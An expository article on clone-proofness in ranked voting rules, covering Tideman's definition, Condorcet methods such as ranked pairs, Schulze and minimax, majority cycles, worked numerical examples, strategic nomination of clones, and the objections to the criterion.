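# Clone-proofness in ranking: near-duplicate candidates and the Condorcet methods that ignore them

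## Rankings, pairwise majorities and cycles

In a ranked election, each voter puts the candidates in order, and a rule combines those orders into a winner or an overall order. The rule is clone-proof, or independent of clones, if adding or removing a near-duplicate of one candidate leaves the standing of all the others unchanged. Most well-studied rules lack this property. It matters wherever it is easy to put forward a second candidate much like the first, as in political elections, votes on rival drafts of a text, and rankings of AI models. Several clone-proof rules are Condorcet methods, which compare the candidates two at a time.

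The economist Tideman (1987) introduced the property in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* with a story from school. At the age of 12, he was running for class treasurer against a girl named Michelle. He made "a quick calculation" and nominated Michelle's best friend, Charlotte. He won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11.

The class used plurality voting, in which each voter names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins. Tideman supposes that Charlotte's 11 voters all had Michelle as their second choice, and Michelle's 12 all had Charlotte. In that case, Michelle would have won 23 to 13 without Charlotte on the ballot, and Charlotte would have won by the same score without Michelle. Most of the class preferred both girls to Tideman, but he won because they split their votes between the two, an effect called vote splitting. A spoiler is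 a losing candidate whose presence prevents another candidate from winning. Delemazure (2026) points out in *Independence of Approximate Clones* that two candidates can spoil the election for each other, as Charlotte and Michelle did here.

Elections for public office show the same pattern. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) cites the 1934 race for governor of Oregon. Peter Zimmerman narrowly lost the Republican primary to Joe Dunne, then ran as an independent. The Democrat, Charles Martin, won with 116,677 votes, against 95,519 for Zimmerman and 86,923 for Dunne. *Split Cycle* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020) discusses Florida in 2000, where George W. Bush finished 537 votes ahead of Al Gore while Ralph Nader took 97,488.

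Whether a spoiler decided these races depends on voters' second choices, which plurality ballots do not record. If all of Nader's voters had still turned out and chosen between the other two, Gore would have needed barely more than half of them to win. Dunne would have needed about two thirds of Zimmerman's voters to beat Martin, so Oregon is the less certain case.

Parties are the usual remedy for vote splitting, since a primary leaves one candidate on each side. Tideman objects that they also deny the whole electorate a choice among similar candidates. The alternative is a better voting rule, which needs more information than one name per ballot.

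### Profiles, rules and ties

A *profile* is the list of all the voters' rankings of the candidates. In the simplest setting, every voter ranks every candidate without ties. A *voting rule* turns any profile into a winner or a set of tied winners. A *ranking rule* turns any profile into one or more rankings of all the candidates. Many procedures can serve as either. For example, a count that eliminates candidates one by one picks a winner, and the reverse order of elimination gives a ranking.

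The allowance for ties is necessary. A rule is *anonymous* if it treats all voters alike, so that swapping two voters' ballots never changes the result, and *neutral* if it treats all candidates alike. If there are two voters, and one ranks x above y while the other ranks y above x, a rule with both properties cannot favour either candidate and must return both. Tideman therefore divides a voting rule into two parts. The first returns the set of winners, and the second, if that set has more than one member, picks from it by lot or by favouring a particular voter.

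Ties can also occur during a count, as when two candidates share last place and one must be eliminated. A common convention is to follow every possible way of breaking the tie and count as a winner anyone who wins in at least one of them. The clone-proofness of ranked pairs, the Condorcet method that Tideman proposed, depends on this convention.

Three rules outside the Condorcet family serve as standard points of comparison:

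- *Plurality*, applied to rankings, counts first places and ignores everything below them.
- The *Borda count* gives a candidate one point for every rival whom a voter ranks lower. With three candidates that means 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and 0 for a third, and the highest total wins.
- *Instant-runoff voting* eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, passes those ballots to the next candidate on each, and repeats until somebody has a majority. It also goes by the names alternative vote, ranked-choice voting and single transferable vote (STV), though the last of these strictly covers elections to several seats as well. Ireland, Australia and some US states use it in one form or the other.

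### Margins and the Condorcet winner

A profile holds the result of every two-candidate contest, because each ranking shows which of any two candidates the voter prefers. The *margin* of x over y is the number of voters who rank x above y minus the number who rank y above x:

M(x, y) = #(x above y) − #(y above x)

A positive margin means that x beats y head to head, and M(y, x) is the same number with the sign reversed.

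In Tideman's class, suppose also that his own 13 voters ranked Michelle second. Michelle then beats him by 23 to 13, a margin of 10, and beats Charlotte by 25 to 11, a margin of 14. That makes her the *Condorcet winner*, the candidate who beats every other candidate head to head. The term is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who founded the theory of voting in the 18th century together with his opponent Jean-Charles de Borda. A *Condorcet method* is a voting or ranking rule that puts the Condorcet winner first whenever there is one. Plurality is not a Condorcet method, since Michelle lost under it.

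Instant-runoff voting can also reject a candidate who beats every other candidate head-to-head. Holliday and Pacuit use a simplified version of the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, with 100 voters: 37 rank the Republican first and the Democrat second, 34 rank the Progressive first and the Democrat second, and 29 rank the Democrat first and the Progressive second. The Democrat beats the Republican by 63 to 37 and the Progressive by 66 to 34. But the Democrat has the fewest first places and is eliminated in the first round, and the Progressive wins.

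For the Borda count the classic case is Condorcet's own, with 81 voters, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* sets out:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 30 | a, b, c |
| 1 | a, c, b |
| 29 | b, a, c |
| 10 | b, c, a |
| 10 | c, a, b |
| 1 | c, b, a |

Candidate a beats b by 41 to 40 and c by 60 to 21, so a is the Condorcet winner. The Borda totals are 101 for a, 109 for b and 33 for c.

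Scholars still disagree about whether a or b should win. The usual case for a is that a majority prefers a to each other candidate, so no challenger could unseat a by majority vote. The mathematician Donald Saari uses the same 81 ballots to argue for b. He sets aside 30 voters who split evenly among the orders abc, bca and cab, and three more who split evenly among acb, cba and bac. He argues that each block should cancel out because it is symmetrical among the candidates. Of the 48 voters left, 28 prefer b to a.

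Holliday and Pacuit reject the cancelling step. They argue that a symmetrical block still contains real majorities, which should count when the full profile has no majority cycle. Inside the block of 30, a leads b by 10. Candidate b wins back 1 in the block of three and 8 among the remaining 48, which leaves a ahead by one vote overall. So a wins only because of voters whom Saari would remove. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proved that no Condorcet method can ignore such blocks in every profile, so anyone who accepts Saari's principle has little reason to use a Condorcet method, clone-proof or not.

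### Cycles

There may be no Condorcet winner at all. Berker and colleagues use this profile of 12 voters:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | a | b | c |
| 4 | b | c | a |
| 3 | c | a | b |

Its *matrix of margins* gives in each row one candidate's margin over each of the others:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| **b** | −4 | 0 | 6 |
| **c** | 2 | −6 | 0 |

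In the first row, a is ahead of b by 4 (8 voters to 4) and behind c by 2 (5 voters to 7). In the second row, b is ahead of c by 6 (9 voters to 3). The other entries are these same margins with the sign reversed. Every row contains a negative number, so every candidate loses to another: a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a. This is a *majority cycle*, and it arises even though each of the 12 voters has a consistent order of preference.

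The matrix contains less information than the profile, but it is enough to determine the Borda result. Its row sums (2 for a, 2 for b, −4 for c) put the candidates in the same order as their Borda points (13, 13 and 10), so a and b tie. Plurality and instant-runoff voting require the rankings themselves. Here a wins under plurality with the most first places, and under instant-runoff by beating b 8 to 4 after c is eliminated.

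When voters rank all the candidates, the margins in a profile are either all even or all odd, depending on the number of voters. Bernard Debord proved in 1987 that the converse also holds, so any set of margins that are all even or all odd comes from some profile. Voting theorists can therefore build an example by writing down margins instead of ballots.

A cycle forces any method to overrule a majority. If a wins, 7 of the 12 voters would rather have had c. If b wins, 8 would rather have had a, and if c wins, 9 would rather have had b. Rankings run into the same trouble, since a ranking is a line and the three majorities form a circle:

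| Ranking | Majorities it overrules | Their margins |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | c over a | 2 |
| b, c, a | a over b | 4 |
| c, a, b | b over c | 6 |
| a, c, b | c over a, b over c | 2 and 6 |
| b, a, c | a over b, c over a | 4 and 2 |
| c, b, a | b over c, a over b | 6 and 4 |

The defining rule of a Condorcet method applies only when a Condorcet winner exists, so it doesn't settle this case. Condorcet methods differ in which majorities they overrule. In a single cycle of three candidates with unequal margins, several of the best-known methods, including minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze, overrule the narrowest majority, so a wins in this example. Copeland's rule counts only how many rivals each candidate beats, so it produces a three-way tie that a tie-break must settle. With four or more candidates, cycles can overlap, and a win may be the narrowest in one cycle but not in another. Methods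 that agree when there are three candidates can then elect different people.

The example also shows that a method can't reasonably be expected to stop every losing candidate from changing the winner. Without b, c beats a by 7 to 5. With b in the race, a method that overrules the narrowest majority elects a. So b changes the winner despite losing, and b is not a near-duplicate of either candidate, because for each pair of candidates some voters rank the third between them. Holliday and Pacuit defend this kind of effect, arguing that b's entry introduces two larger majorities that a fair rule has to take into account. Clone-proofness requires only that *duplicates* not have this effect.

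The *Smith set* is the smallest group of candidates who each beat everyone outside the group. These are the candidates whom a cycle can leave in contention. If there is a Condorcet winner, the Smith set contains only that candidate. In the 12-voter profile, it consists of a, b and c, and adding a fourth candidate whom every voter ranks last does not change it. Ranked pairs, Schulze and Copeland always elect someone from the Smith set, but minimax sometimes does not.

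Cycles are rare in public elections. In the data from *BallotRank* (2026), a paper on a new Condorcet method, there was a Condorcet winner in 536 of 538 ranked-choice elections from across the United States and 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections, but in only 73.62% of 22,309 polls from a free online voting service. Some of the remaining polls may have had no cycle, since a poll with few voters can easily produce an exact tie between two leading candidates, which also leaves nobody who beats everyone. All Condorcet methods agree when a Condorcet winner exists, so the choice among them could have changed the winner in at most 16 of the 1,608 public elections, but in up to about 26% of the online polls.

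## What a clone is and what clone-proofness requires

Tideman defines clones by the ballots alone. A group of candidates is a *clone set* if no voter ranks an outsider between two of its members or tied with any of them. The group must have at least two members and leave out at least one candidate, because nobody can separate a single candidate or the whole field. Each voter may rank the members in any order.

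Given the second choices that Tideman supposes, Michelle and Charlotte are a clone set. Tideman's 13 voters put him first, so the girls are next to each other on those ballots too. If one of Michelle's voters had ranked Tideman second, the girls would not have been clones.

Others defined similar concepts at about the same time. In 1984 A. Chaudhuri and D. Roy defined a "party or ideological group" in the same way, along with two matching criteria against the proliferation of candidates. In 1986 T. M. Zavist defined "adjacent candidates", which are pairs of clones.

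### The two conditions

The formal version comes from Zavist and Tideman (1989), in *Complete Independence of Clones in the Ranked Pairs Rule*. Write V(A, s) for the set of winners that a voting rule V returns when the candidates are A and the profile is s. Write A∖x and s∖x for the same candidates and profile with candidate x deleted. The rule is clone-proof if it meets two conditions for every profile:

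- *Clone condition*: if C is a clone set and x belongs to it, then V(A, s) contains a member of C if and only if V(A∖x, s∖x) contains a member of C∖x.
- *Outsider condition*: if x is a clone and y is not a clone of x, then y is in V(A, s) if and only if y is in V(A∖x, s∖x).

So deleting a clone does not change whether a member of its clone set wins, or whether any given candidate outside the set wins. The conditions also apply to adding clones, because they are stated as "if and only if".

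The 12-voter cycle among a, b and c can serve as a test. Call the first candidate a1 and add a clone, a2:

| Voters | Without a2 | With a2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | a1, b, c | a1, a2, b, c |
| 2 | a1, b, c | a2, a1, b, c |
| 4 | b, c, a1 | b, c, a1, a2 |
| 3 | c, a1, b | c, a2, a1, b |

Plurality elects a1 when a2 is not in the race. With a2 in the race, a1 has 3 first places and a2 has 2, so b wins with 4. Plurality therefore fails both conditions.

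The Borda count fails only the outsider condition here. Without a2, a1 and b tie for first. With a2, a1 wins with 20 points, followed by a2 with 18 and b and c with 17 each. A member of the clone set wins in both cases, but adding a2 means that b, an outsider, no longer shares first place.

Instant-runoff voting elects a1 in both cases. It eliminates a2 first and transfers a2's two ballots to a1. The count then continues as it did without a2. Tideman showed that this holds in general. When a clone is eliminated, its votes pass to another clone as long as any remain, so the last clone left has exactly the votes it would have had alone.

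Electowiki's *Independence of clone alternatives* distinguishes three kinds of failure. In vote splitting, cloning the winner makes an outsider win. In teaming, cloning a loser makes that candidate or the clone win. In crowding, cloning a loser changes the winner from one outsider to another. Crowding doesn't violate the clone condition, because no clone wins before or after, so an outsider condition is needed even when there are no ties.

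Neither condition determines whether a1 or a2 should win when both run. A separate property, composition consistency, deals with that choice. The conditions also apply only to the set of tied winners, not to how a tie is broken. If a1, a2 and b tie and an equal lottery decides, one of the clones wins with probability 2/3, whereas a1 would have won with probability 1/2 if a2 had not run. Tideman therefore recommends drawing a voter at random and electing the tied candidate that voter ranks highest.

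### Hard cases

Two candidates can be clones without being alike. Suppose six voters rank the moderate left candidate first, followed by the moderate right, the far left and the far right. Five others rank the moderate right candidate first, followed by the moderate left, the far right and the far left. The two extremists are a clone set, although they may agree on nothing. Zavist and Tideman think of clones as candidates whom voters see as close together, but they grant that the ballots can't prove this. Perhaps no voter happened to hold the views that would separate the candidates.

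The definition causes no problem in this example, since every voter prefers both moderates to both extremists. It matters more when the clones could win. In the simplified Burlington election, the Democrat and the Progressive are adjacent on all 100 ballots, so they are clones despite belonging to rival parties. A clone-proof rule must elect one of them, because the Democrat would beat the Republican in a two-way race.

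Two candidates with the same programme are not clones if even one voter ranks another candidate between them. In a large electorate, at least one voter almost certainly will, so later work measures how close candidates are to being clones.

Clone sets can also overlap. Electowiki gives an example with two voters, one of whom ranks A, B, C and the other C, B, A. Both {A, B} and {B, C} are clone sets, so the ballots do not show which candidate is a copy of which. Clone-proofness doesn't require identifying the copy, because it compares the election before and after deleting a clone.

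The comparison still shows that A and C must both be winners. If A drops out, B and C tie at one vote each, and an anonymous and neutral rule returns both. Since C is not a clone of A, the outsider condition requires C to win the full election too. Deleting C shows the same for A. B may win or lose, depending on the rule. Instant-runoff voting eliminates B first, while ranked pairs returns all three candidates because every margin is zero.

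Electowiki uses the same ballots to compare two lotteries, only the first of which is clone-proof. The first draws a ballot at random and elects its first choice, which gives C a chance of one half with or without A. The second draws two candidates at random and elects the one a majority prefers, tossing a coin for a tie, which gives C a chance of one third with A and one half without.

Overlapping clone sets complicate the obvious shortcut of reducing each clone set to one candidate and then applying any rule. With these two voters, it is unclear whether to merge A with B or B with C. Tideman rejected the shortcut for a different reason. A few ballots can decide whether a group passes the test for clones, so a tiny change in the votes could determine whether candidates are merged.

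Finally, two candidates can fare alike in majority comparisons although voters separate them. Take these 11 voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | a, b, d |
| 4 | d, b, a |
| 3 | b, a, d |

Candidate b beats both a and d by 7 to 4. The *majority tournament* records who beats whom, and a *component* of it is a group whose members all beat the same outsiders and lose to the same outsiders. So a and d form a component, but they are not a clone set, because eight voters rank b between them.

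Instant-runoff voting shows why the difference matters. When all three candidates run, b has the fewest first places and is eliminated, and a then beats d by 7 to 4. Without d, b beats a by 7 to 4. Adding d therefore changes the winner from b to a, but this doesn't violate clone-proofness, which applies only to candidates that no voter separates by ranking another candidate between them.

A method that uses only the margins cannot make this distinction. Seven voters ranking b, a, d and four ranking d, a, b produce the same margins, so the method must return the same result for both profiles, even though a and d are clones on these ballots. More generally, by Debord's theorem, whenever the members of a group have equal margins against each outsider, some profile with those margins makes the group a clone set. A clone-proof method based on margins therefore ignores these look-alikes too.

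*A Continuous Rating Method for Preferential Voting. The Complete Case* (Camps, Mora and Saumell, 2009) proves this directly for the Schulze method. The theorem applies whenever the members of a set all have the same pairwise results against each outsider, even if ballots don't rank them next to each other. It does not extend to every component, because members of a component may beat the same outsider by different margins.

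Camps and colleagues also let a group count as clones when a voter ranks a candidate outside the group level with every member, whereas one such ballot disqualifies the group under Tideman's definition.

### From winners to whole rankings

A ranking rule has to place the clones as well as the outsiders, and researchers have extended the property to rankings in different ways.

Freeman, Brill and Conitzer (2014), in *On the Axiomatic Characterization of Runoff Voting Rules*, let the highest-ranked clone stand for its set. They remove the other clones from the final ranking and require the result to match the ranking from before the cloning. If the rule returns several tied rankings, the whole collection must match. Boehmer, Bredereck and Peters (2022), in *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules*, use this definition as their standard but also define a variant that keeps the lowest-ranked clone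 instead. Camps and colleagues require that no other candidate come between the clones in the final ranking and that merging the clones into one candidate change nothing else.

The 12-voter profile shows how the three versions differ. Instant-runoff voting ranks candidates in reverse order of elimination. The second rule in the table, which Boehmer and colleagues call Sequential-Veto-Winner, puts the candidate whom the fewest voters rank last at the top, deletes that candidate, and repeats for each lower position.

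| Rule | Ranking without a2 | Ranking with a2 | Highest clone stands for the set | Lowest clone stands for the set | Clones stay together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant-runoff | a1, b, c | a1, b, c, a2 | passes | fails | fails |
| Sequential-Veto-Winner | b, c, a1 | a1, b, c, a2 | fails | passes | fails |
| Schulze | a1, b, c | a1 and a2 level, b, c | passes | passes | passes |

Instant-runoff voting and Sequential-Veto-Winner return the same ranking when a2 runs. Whether that ranking is acceptable depends on the ranking the method returns without a2 and on which clone represents the pair.

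Only the version that uses the highest clone, or a stronger version, protects the winner. If the highest clone keeps the original candidate's place, a clone comes first exactly when the original did, and both conditions for winners follow. The version that uses the lowest clone protects last place. Under Sequential-Veto-Winner, adding a2 changes the winner from b to a1, so this rule is not clone-proof as a way of choosing a winner.

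Reversing every ballot and the final ranking turns one version into the other, because last places become first places and the lowest clone becomes the highest. Freeman and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions such as respect for unanimous ballots, instant-runoff voting is the only rule that passes their version among those that repeatedly eliminate the candidate with the lowest score. They left open whether other rules of this type might pass for winners alone. Boehmer and colleagues reversed the ballots to obtain the matching result that Sequential-Veto-Winner is the only rule that passes the lowest-clone version among those that repeatedly pick out the candidate with the highest score.

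The version that requires clones to stay together is the strictest of the three. If no outsider ranks between the clones, the highest and lowest clones hold the same place relative to everyone else, so a rule that passes this version also passes the other two. Conversely, if a rule returns one ranking without ties and passes both other versions, no outsider can rank between the clones.

The stricter requirement matters when people use the whole ranking. In the example, 8 of the 12 voters prefer a1 to b, and 8 prefer a2 to b, but instant-runoff voting ranks a1 first, b second and a2 last. If a1 withdraws, a2 moves from last place to first. This is not a problem if the ranking is used only to fill one office, but it makes the lower places a poor guide to how the voters compare the candidates.

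A weaker version of clone-proofness exists for proportional rankings, which order candidates so that those at the top together represent the electorate. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018) requires the highest-ranked clone to take the original candidate's place and the places above it to stay the same, but allows the places below it to change.

### How it differs from other independence conditions

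Clone-proofness is one of several conditions on what happens when a candidate drops out. The best known is *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which requires that deleting any candidate leave the order of the others unchanged. Kenneth Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem shows that, with three or more candidates, a ranking rule that respects unanimous preferences can satisfy this condition only by making one voter a dictator. Zavist and Tideman present clone-proofness as a weaker condition of this kind that practical rules can satisfy.

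*Independence of losers* is a weaker condition, requiring only that deleting a losing candidate not change the winner. Majority cycles also rule this out for any method that settles two-candidate contests by majority and always picks a single winner. In the 12-voter cycle, any single winner would lose to one of the others if the third dropped out, so such a method can satisfy the condition only by declaring all three tied.

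Independence of losers does not imply clone-proofness, because it does not restrict what happens when a *winner* drops out. A rule that ignores the ballots and elects whoever comes first in the alphabet is independent of losers, since deleting a loser never changes the result. But if Adams and Clark are clones and Baker is the third candidate, Adams wins, and if Adams withdraws, Baker wins, although the clone condition requires Clark to win.

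H. Peyton Young proposed a milder condition, *local independence of irrelevant alternatives*, under which deleting the first or last candidate in the final ranking leaves the others in the same order. Kemeny's rule chooses the ranking with the fewest disagreements with the ballots, where each pair of candidates that a voter orders the other way counts as one disagreement. The rule satisfies Young's condition, but Tideman showed that it is not clone-proof.

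Instant-runoff voting is the opposite case. In the simplified Burlington election, it ranks the Progressive first, the Republican second and the Democrat last. Deleting the Progressive moves the Democrat above the Republican. This violates Young's condition but not clone-proofness, because the Democrat takes the place of his clone. Boehmer and colleagues note that rules of this type satisfy half of Young's condition, since deleting the last-placed candidate only skips the first elimination.

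*Independence of Smith-dominated alternatives* requires that deleting a candidate outside the Smith set never change the winner. Electowiki's *Local independence of irrelevant alternatives* derives this criterion from Young's condition and majority rule for two candidates, so Kemeny's rule, which satisfies both, also satisfies the criterion. Instant-runoff voting fails it. In Burlington, the Democrat is the only member of the Smith set, but deleting the Republican changes the winner from the Progressive to the Democrat.

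| Condition | Who drops out | What must not change | Instant-runoff | Kemeny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | anyone | the order of the others | fails | fails |
| Independence of losers | any loser | the winners | fails | fails |
| Local independence of irrelevant alternatives | the first or last in the ranking | the order of the others | fails | passes |
| Independence of Smith-dominated alternatives | anyone outside the Smith set | the winners | fails | passes |
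| Clone-proofness | any clone | whether the clone set wins, and which outsiders win | passes | fails |

Independence of Smith-dominated alternatives and clone-proofness thus protect against different additions. The first stops candidates outside the Smith set from changing the winner, even if they are unlike the leaders. It does not protect against a duplicate of a leading candidate in a cycle. In the 12-voter example, a1, a2, b and c all belong to the Smith set, so the condition does not apply to the removal of a2. A method can have both properties. Tideman showed that the ranked pairs winner depends only on the candidates in the Smith set, and that the method is clone-proof except, possibly, when certain margins tie.

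## Why copies should not count, and the objections

The first argument for clone-proofness uses a spatial model of elections. Each candidate occupies a point in a space of attributes, such as a left-right scale, and voters prefer candidates closer to their own position. Zavist and Tideman argue from this model in three steps.

Two candidates are clones if every voter sees them at the same point. For each voter, a third candidate is then either closer than both or farther away than both, so nobody ranks the third between them.

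Second, candidates who are clones on the ballots may share a point, or at least lie arbitrarily close together, but the ballots cannot prove it. Suppose three candidates stand at 2, 3 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. Only voters between 5 and 5.5 rank the candidate at 8 between the other two. If no voter falls in that band, the candidates at 2 and 3 are clones despite their different positions. The band narrows as those two candidates move closer together.

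Third, the number of candidates at each point should not affect which point wins. If x and y share a point and x deserves to win, then y should win when x is unavailable, even if every voter prefers x to y. That preference is no reason to rank y below anyone else, because every voter who prefers x to some outsider also prefers y to that outsider.

The second step is the weak one because the model justifies ignoring true duplicates, but clone-proofness also applies to groups that pass the test on the ballots by accident. However, a voting rule uses only the ballots, and true duplicates could have produced the same ones, so a rule that handles true duplicates correctly must treat accidental clones the same way.

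### What cycles leave of consistency

Zavist and Tideman's second argument begins with a more ambitious requirement, that a rule choose consistently from different sets of candidates. Ehlers and Weymark (2001), in *Candidate Stability and Nonbinary Social Choice*, give an exact version, which they call Arrow's choice axiom. Under this axiom, if some candidates are removed and at least one original winner remains, the new winners must be exactly the remaining original winners.

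Majority cycles make this impossible for any rule that settles two-candidate contests by majority. In the 12-voter cycle, such a rule can be independent of losers only if it declares all three candidates tied. Even that tie violates Arrow's axiom, which would require a and b to remain tied after c withdrew, although a beats b by 8 to 4.

Clone-proofness is a weaker form of consistency that practical rules can achieve. Some rules also achieve another weaker form, Young's local independence condition, so there must be a further reason to prefer clone-proofness. Arrow's axiom also requires nothing when the only winner withdraws. The requirement that another clone then win comes from the spatial argument.

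### Nominating copies

The strategic argument concerns who gets onto the ballot. Berker and colleagues point out that under a clone-proof rule, a party need not worry about how many candidates it fields, as long as it does not mind which of them wins. Suppose that in the 1934 Oregon race, everyone who voted for Zimmerman or Dunne, the two rival Republicans, preferred both of them to the Democrat, Martin. The two would then have been clones, and either would have beaten Martin head-to-head by 182,442 votes to 116,677. A clone-proof rule would have elected one of them whether or not Zimmerman ran.

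Opponents can exploit vote splitting too. *Cloning in Elections* (Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko, 2011) cites a 2010 *New York Times* report about a Republican operative who recruited drifters and homeless people to run as Greens. He admitted that they might take votes from the Democrats.

Elkind and colleagues worked out which losing candidates a campaign manager could turn into winners by adding clones. In their model, the manager may clone any candidate any number of times. Each voter ranks a candidate's clones together, but the manager does not control the order within the group. The manager succeeds if the favoured candidate or one of its clones wins or ties for first place. Cloning is more predictable than recruiting a new kind of candidate, because the manager knows that each voter will rank the clones next to the original.

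| Rule | Losers who can win if voters order the clones favourably | Losers who can win however voters order the clones |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | anyone with a first place | nobody |
| Veto (fewest last places wins) | anyone | anyone |
| Borda | anyone, unless all voters prefer the same rival | some |
| Copeland, with an odd number of voters | anyone in the uncovered set | anyone in the uncovered set |
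| Minimax | anyone, unless all voters prefer the same rival | nobody |

The *uncovered set* leaves out a candidate only if some rival beats that candidate and also everyone whom that candidate beats.

The 12-voter cycle shows that a few clones can change the result under some of these rules. Under plurality, a wins with 5 first places, against 4 for b and 3 for c. If a and b each run in two versions and voters order the versions at random, c wins or ties with a probability of about 55%. With ten versions of each, the probability exceeds 99%. Under veto, b wins with 3 last places, against 4 for a and 5 for c. Adding one copy of c guarantees that a version of c wins instead, because one of the two versions must have at most 2 of the 5 last places.

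Elkind and colleagues also give an example for the Borda count. Three voters rank a, c, b, d and one ranks d, c, b, a, so a wins with 9 points to c's 8. If b is replaced with three clones, c beats a by 16 points to 15, whatever order voters rank the clones in, even though three of the four voters rank a first.

A runoff between the two candidates with the most first-place votes is also vulnerable. In another of their examples, 8 of 17 voters rank c first, and the other 9 rank c last and divide their first-place votes equally among three rivals. Candidate c reaches the runoff but loses 9 to 8, whichever rival it faces. But if c is replaced by two versions that get 4 first-place votes each, both reach the runoff, so one of them wins.

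### Deciding whether to run

Candidates also decide for themselves whether to run. A rule is *candidate-stable* if no candidate would gain by withdrawing when all the other potential candidates run. Plurality is not candidate-stable. In the 12-voter cycle, b wins when a2 runs, but a2 could make a1 win by withdrawing, and a2 presumably prefers a1 to b.

Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2001), in *Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures*, proved that this problem is almost universal. Their theorem, as Ehlers and Weymark state it, assumes that there are at least three potential candidates and at least two voters, that no candidate votes, and that all candidates rank themselves first. It applies to voting rules that always pick one winner, use only the voters' rankings of those who run, and elect anyone whom all voters rank first. Such a rule is candidate-stable only if it has a dictator, a voter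 whose favourite among those running wins whenever everyone runs or all but one do.

Ehlers and Weymark's proof allows for candidates with any preferences about their rivals. If a loser's withdrawal would change the winner from x to y, that loser may prefer y to x and would then withdraw. A stable rule must therefore pick the same winner when any one loser withdraws. This requirement is Arrow's choice axiom, applied to the full field and to every field with one candidate missing. A version of Arrow's impossibility theorem by the economists Grether and Plott covers this case and implies that the rule has a dictator.

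Candidate b can have this incentive in the 12-voter cycle without a2. Under a method that overrules the narrowest majority, b's withdrawal changes the winner from a to c. All of b's first-place voters rank c second, and b could easily prefer c to a as well.

*Necessary President in Elections with Parties* (2026) notes that if candidates can vote, non-dictatorial rules can be both unanimous and candidate-stable. But Ehlers and Weymark observe that when two or more candidates vote and each ranks themselves first, the unanimity requirement never applies. If unanimity ignores candidates' votes for themselves, and no loser's withdrawal may change the winner, only dictatorial rules meet both conditions.

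Berker and colleagues obtain a much more favourable result by restricting what candidates want. They define the distance between two candidates as the size of the smallest clone set containing both, minus one. For this purpose the whole field counts as a clone set, so every pair has a distance. In the 12-voter cycle with a2, the distance from a1 to a2 is 1, and from a1 to b or c it is 3. They assume that every candidate prefers a closer winner to a more distant one, and any winner to none.

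Under these assumptions, if a clone-proof rule always picks a single winner, running is a *dominant strategy*. It is at least as good for a candidate as staying out, whatever the others do. The proof considers what happens when a candidate, x, enters:

- If x wins, x gets the best possible outcome.
- If the winner stays the same, x loses nothing.
- If the winner changes from y to z, take any clone set that contains x and y. A member of it wins without x, so by the clone condition a member must also win with x. Hence z belongs to every clone set that contains x and y, and is at least as close to x as y is.

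This does not contradict the theorem of Dutta and colleagues, in which candidates can care about differences that the clone structure does not record. The three-candidate cycle has no clones, so b is at distance 2 from both a and c. If b withdrew, the winner would still change from a to c, but the model treats b as indifferent between them. When the ballots contain no clones, every candidate is indifferent among all rivals, so running is a dominant strategy even under plurality. The result is therefore informative only when there are clones, and exact clones are rare in large electorates. It also leaves out the cost of running. Berker and colleagues mention that a party with a fixed campaign budget may still have good reason to back only one candidate.

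Condorcet methods also have a defence that does not depend on clones. A Condorcet winner still beats everyone else after a loser withdraws, so no loser can change the result by leaving. Nearly all the public elections in the *BallotRank* data had a Condorcet winner, so a Condorcet method, clone-proof or not, would rarely have given a candidate this reason to withdraw. Tideman likewise considers the failure of clone-proofness less serious in Condorcet methods than in plurality or Borda. The strategic argument is therefore a strong reason to abandon plurality and Borda, but a weaker one for choosing among Condorcet methods.

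### Objections

One objection is that the ballots may group candidates who have nothing in common, such as a far-left and a far-right candidate whom everyone ranks at the bottom. Berker and colleagues raise this objection to their own model, which assumes that each of these extremists would rather see the other win than a moderate. They suggest that a measure based on the candidates' left-to-right order might work better in such cases.

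The objection weakens this account of candidates' motives more than it weakens the case for clone-proofness. Whatever the reason two candidates are clones, every voter ranks both on the same side of each outsider, so deleting one removes no information about how the other compares head to head with the outsiders.

A defender of the Borda count would reply that head-to-head comparisons are not the only evidence. According to Tideman, Borda reasoned that each candidate a voter ranks below x should add equally to the estimate of x's merit. On this view, c should gain when voters rank it above three versions of b instead of one.

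This rationale is hard to accept for true duplicates. If a voter ranks c above b, ranking c above a second copy of b is no further evidence of c's merit. The rationale is more plausible when the candidates differ, since a voter who puts several distinct candidates between c and a may well see a large gap between the two. Accidental clones can be distinct candidates, and a clone-proof rule must disregard this evidence for them too. Someone who finds the evidence persuasive has reason to reject clone-proofness, and also Condorcet methods, which can elect a candidate who does not have the highest Borda score.

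Clone-proofness may also restrict how a method weighs majorities. Ranked pairs and minimax both give a larger majority priority over any number of smaller ones, even if the difference is a single vote. Tideman concedes that this may seem inappropriate, but believes that a clone-proof method based on margins has to work this way. Each copy of a candidate repeats that candidate's wins and losses, so if enough small majorities could outweigh a large one, a party could create them by nominating copies.

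Tideman himself objected on practical grounds that minimax, which elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is narrowest, is simpler to explain than ranked pairs. Minimax is safe against pairs of clones and fails only when three or more clones form a cycle among themselves and certain other conditions hold. Tideman judged such cases extremely improbable, and suggested that for "all but the most sophisticated electorates" the simplicity of minimax might be worth the small loss of protection against clones.

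Simulations by Elkind and colleagues partly support him. Their general recipe for manipulating minimax requires a cycle in which every clone loses to another clone on every ballot, or on all but one. In a million random trials for each of four combinations of voters and clones, the cycle appeared once with five voters and 20 clones, three times with five voters and 50 clones, and never with seven voters. The trials show that the general recipe is impractical, but they do not measure how often minimax fails, because a milder cycle can be enough when the candidate who benefits already has substantial support.

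Finally, one shortcut is to hold a contest within each clone set, eliminate all but the winner, and then apply any voting rule. Tideman objects that a few ballots could decide whether clones are merged this way, which is part of what he calls a lack of "coherence".

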